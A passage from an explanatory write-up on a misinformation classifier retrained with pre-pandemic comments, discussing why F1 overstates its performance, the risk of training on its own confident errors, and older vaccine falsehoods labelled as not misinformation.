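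Random comments gave most of the gain in F1, but confident mistakes were much better at removing false alarms and brought the share of comments flagged during the pandemic close to the 1.7% that the annotators had found. In the last row, the classifier's errors became part of its training data, which is a risk for systems that train on their own confident answers, as Zhou and colleagues' does.

F1 is a poor measure here of how much misinformation the retrained model still catches. Only 558 of the 6,192 test items were misinformation, so always answering "not misinformation" would have given an F1 of 86.7, almost as high as the original model's. The retrained model was right on 95.3% of the items, so it made about 290 errors. If all of them were missed misinformation, it would have caught only about half of the 558 items. A team that copied the method would have to measure recall on known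 falsehoods separately.

The method carries over to any story with a clear starting date, since posts from before an event cannot contain rumours about it. But they can contain older falsehoods. Yoo and Khudabukhsh read 200 of the added comments and found two that repeated conspiracy theories about tuberculosis and flu vaccines. The method had labelled both "not misinformation", which is correct for a classifier meant to detect only COVID-19 misinformation but wrong for one meant to detect every kind.
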